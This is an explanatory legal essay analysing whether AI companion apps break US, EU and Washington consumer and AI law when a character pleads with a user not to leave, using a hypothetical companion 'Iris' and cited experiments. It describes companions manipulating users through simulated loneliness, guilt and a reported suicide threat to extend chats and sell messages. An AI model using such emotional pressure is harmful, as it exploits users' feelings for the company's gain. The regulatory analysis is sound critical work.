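Suppose Dan, an adult, tells his AI companion Iris that he is going to bed. Iris replies, "Please don't go. I get so lonely when you're not here." Dan knows Iris is software. He stays for ten minutes, runs out of free messages, and pays $5 for more because stopping there would feel unkind.

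| Rule | What a regulator would have to prove |
|---|---|
| US ban on deceptive practices | The reply would probably mislead a reasonable user about something that affects a decision about the product |
| US ban on unfair practices | It causes substantial injury that users can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh |
| Article 5 of the EU AI Act | A manipulative or deceptive technique impairs the user's ability to decide, changes the decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm |
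| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | The practice is misleading, aggressive or otherwise unfair, and is likely to lead an average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made |
| Washington's companion law, from January 2027 | The company failed to take reasonable measures to stop such replies to minors |

### Deception and unfairness in the United States

Iris's claim to be lonely is made up, but the company would answer that no reasonable adult believes a program gets lonely. The FTC could reply with evidence of what users actually believe. One woman Chen and Hiniker interviewed came to believe that her companion felt alive only while they were talking. A survey of Iris's users could show whether such beliefs are unusual. If one in five believed that Iris suffered when they left, the company would find it harder to call her claim harmless dialogue.

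The agency would also have to show that the belief affected customers' decisions. It normally presumes that an express claim about a product is important to customers, but the company could argue that Iris was speaking in character and not describing the app. The best evidence would be an experiment showing that users who got the plea bought more messages than users who got a plain good night. The company may well have run this test already, since Chai and Meta both tested their characters on randomly chosen users.

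Even that test has a weakness, because a plea can raise sales by making people feel rude, without misleading anyone about loneliness. Dan, for example, paid although he did not believe Iris was lonely. The ban on unfair practices fits his case better because it doesn't require a false belief.

The difficulty here is proving the injury. Ten minutes of lost sleep is not a substantial injury, and neither is $5 for one person, but the FTC's 1980 letter on unfairness accepts that a small harm to many people can be. If the plea persuaded 200,000 users to spend an extra $5 each, the total would be $1 million. The company would then argue that users could have avoided the loss by closing the app. The same letter cites a dance studio that kept customers in a room, but only his own feelings kept Dan in the chat. A regulator would have to persuade a court that pressure on those feelings can make a loss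 hard to avoid, and would have a better chance if the users had told the app they were lonely or ill.

### Article 5 and significant harm

Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since February 2025 and bans certain uses of AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. One of its bans covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Despite the word "purposefully", this ban may still cover a company whose model learned to plead with users without being designed to, because it applies to techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices also recognise that a system can learn to manipulate from its training data or from user feedback.

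The harder requirement is significant harm. The act's preamble describes this as a sufficiently important adverse effect on someone's physical or psychological health or financial interests, and mentions harm that accumulates over time. The most effective line in the Harvard experiment kept people for about 82 extra seconds. If it worked equally well every night for a year, which nobody has tested, the extra time would add up to about eight hours. Few people would call that significant harm on its own. A regulator would need a user who had lost sleep for months, spent far more than they could afford, or become ill, and would then have to link that harm to the pleading rather than to everything else the companion did.

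The article also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but it doesn't list loneliness. A regulator might argue that an isolated widower is in a vulnerable social situation, but the argument would be weak because the preamble's examples are people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities. Someone with dementia fits the list much more easily, but the regulator would still have to prove significant harm.

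For these reasons, Article 5 fits the suicide threat that frightened one of Chen and Hiniker's participants better than it fits Iris. Such a threat could plausibly harm someone's health the first time they read it.

### European consumer law

The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive may be more useful because it has no threshold of significant harm. An authority has to show that a practice is likely to lead an average consumer to make a "transactional decision" they would not have made otherwise. Dan's $5 purchase is plainly such a decision. The ten free minutes are less clear, but the European Commission's 2021 guidance also treats a decision to continue using an online service as transactional.

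A practice can be aggressive under the directive if it uses "undue influence", which means exploiting a position of power to put pressure on a consumer. An authority would have to explain what power the company has over Dan. It might argue that the company controls how his companion behaves, stores what he has confided and decides when the conversation will cost money. The company would reply that Dan can leave whenever he likes. If Dan had told Iris in an earlier chat that his father had just died, the authority could also cite a provision on exploiting a serious misfortune that the trader is aware of. It is uncertain, though, whether a company is "aware" of something that only its software has stored.

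The directive also lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, and two of them resemble the behavior of a pleading character. A seller may not tell customers that the seller's job or livelihood is at risk unless they buy, or create the impression that they cannot leave the premises until they sign a contract. Neither ban literally applies to Iris, who has no livelihood and talks to customers in a chat, not on premises. But lawmakers evidently thought some appeals to pity and some obstacles to leaving were bad enough to forbid without proof that they affected anyone.

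A planned EU law, the Digital Fairness Act, could add a ban written for apps. The European Commission consulted the public from July to October 2025 on subjects including dark patterns and addictive design, and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must approve it before it becomes law, which often takes years, so Dan can't rely on it now.

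### State bans on manipulative techniques

Washington's law comes closest to explicitly describing the Iris problem. From January 2027, it will require companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" in companions for minors. These techniques include simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation, cut down their use or delete their account, and telling a user that they must spend money to maintain the relationship.

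If Dan were 15, a regulator would not have to prove that he believed Iris, suffered any injury, or would otherwise have gone to bed. The reply matches the description. The dispute would be over whether the company knew or should have known his age and whether its measures were reasonable. An audit like the Harvard one would be useful evidence. If a company's characters simulate distress in two of every 1,000 goodbyes, it can say that its filter occasionally fails, but at 200 in 1,000 it would struggle to show that it had a working filter.

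This part of the law doesn't protect Dan, because he is an adult. It also wouldn't cover the tactic that worked best in the experiments, since "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" expresses no distress, loneliness or guilt. A company could remove every reply that expresses loneliness, keep the teasing ones, and possibly keep users in the conversation longer than before.

### Free speech, vague words and the user's choice

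Companies can object that a character's lines are speech, and that a state that bans characters from simulating loneliness is deciding which emotions a fictional person may express. Nobody would accept such a rule for novels. In May 2025, the judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI wrote that she was not yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech, but that was an early ruling by one trial court.

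The objection is weak against a case like JDI's, because the US Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech. It is stronger against a law that lists feelings a character may not express. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by regulating what the app does rather than what the character feels, for example by forbidding the app to offer paid messages for a few minutes after a user says goodbye. Iris's author could still write her as lonely, but the company couldn't use her loneliness to sell Dan messages just after he said goodbye.

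Others object that terms such as "manipulative" and "excessive praise" are too vague for a company to follow. The Harvard team counted "You're leaving already?" as manipulative, though many people say this to relatives without meaning to manipulate them. State laws could also differ on what they allow. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and warns that a patchwork of laws complicates compliance without protecting children. She prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

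A general ban on manipulation can fairly be criticized as vague, but a rule about goodbyes is less so. "I'm going to bed" is a clear signal, and a company can send its characters a thousand such messages and read the replies before releasing a new model. Such a rule would also be the kind of targeted safeguard that Ambrose recommends. The documented harm is small, though, since the experiments measured a delay of about a minute among adults. To justify heavy penalties, a state would need better evidence about children or about the effects of months with the same character.

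Some adults want a companion that says it misses them. App reviewers praised human-like design more often than they criticised it, and a user may have written the clingy persona on purpose. It would be patronising to forbid this to someone who understands and enjoys it. But choosing an affectionate companion isn't obviously the same as choosing one that argues when the user says goodnight. In the Harvard experiment, about three-quarters of the people who replied to a manipulative message repeated that they wanted to leave.

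A company that believes its users want characters to plead with them to stay could ask them by offering a setting, off by default, that lets a character object when the user says goodbye. The company would have a good response to a regulator if most users turned it on, but would find it hard to keep claiming that customers had chosen the pleading if hardly anyone did.
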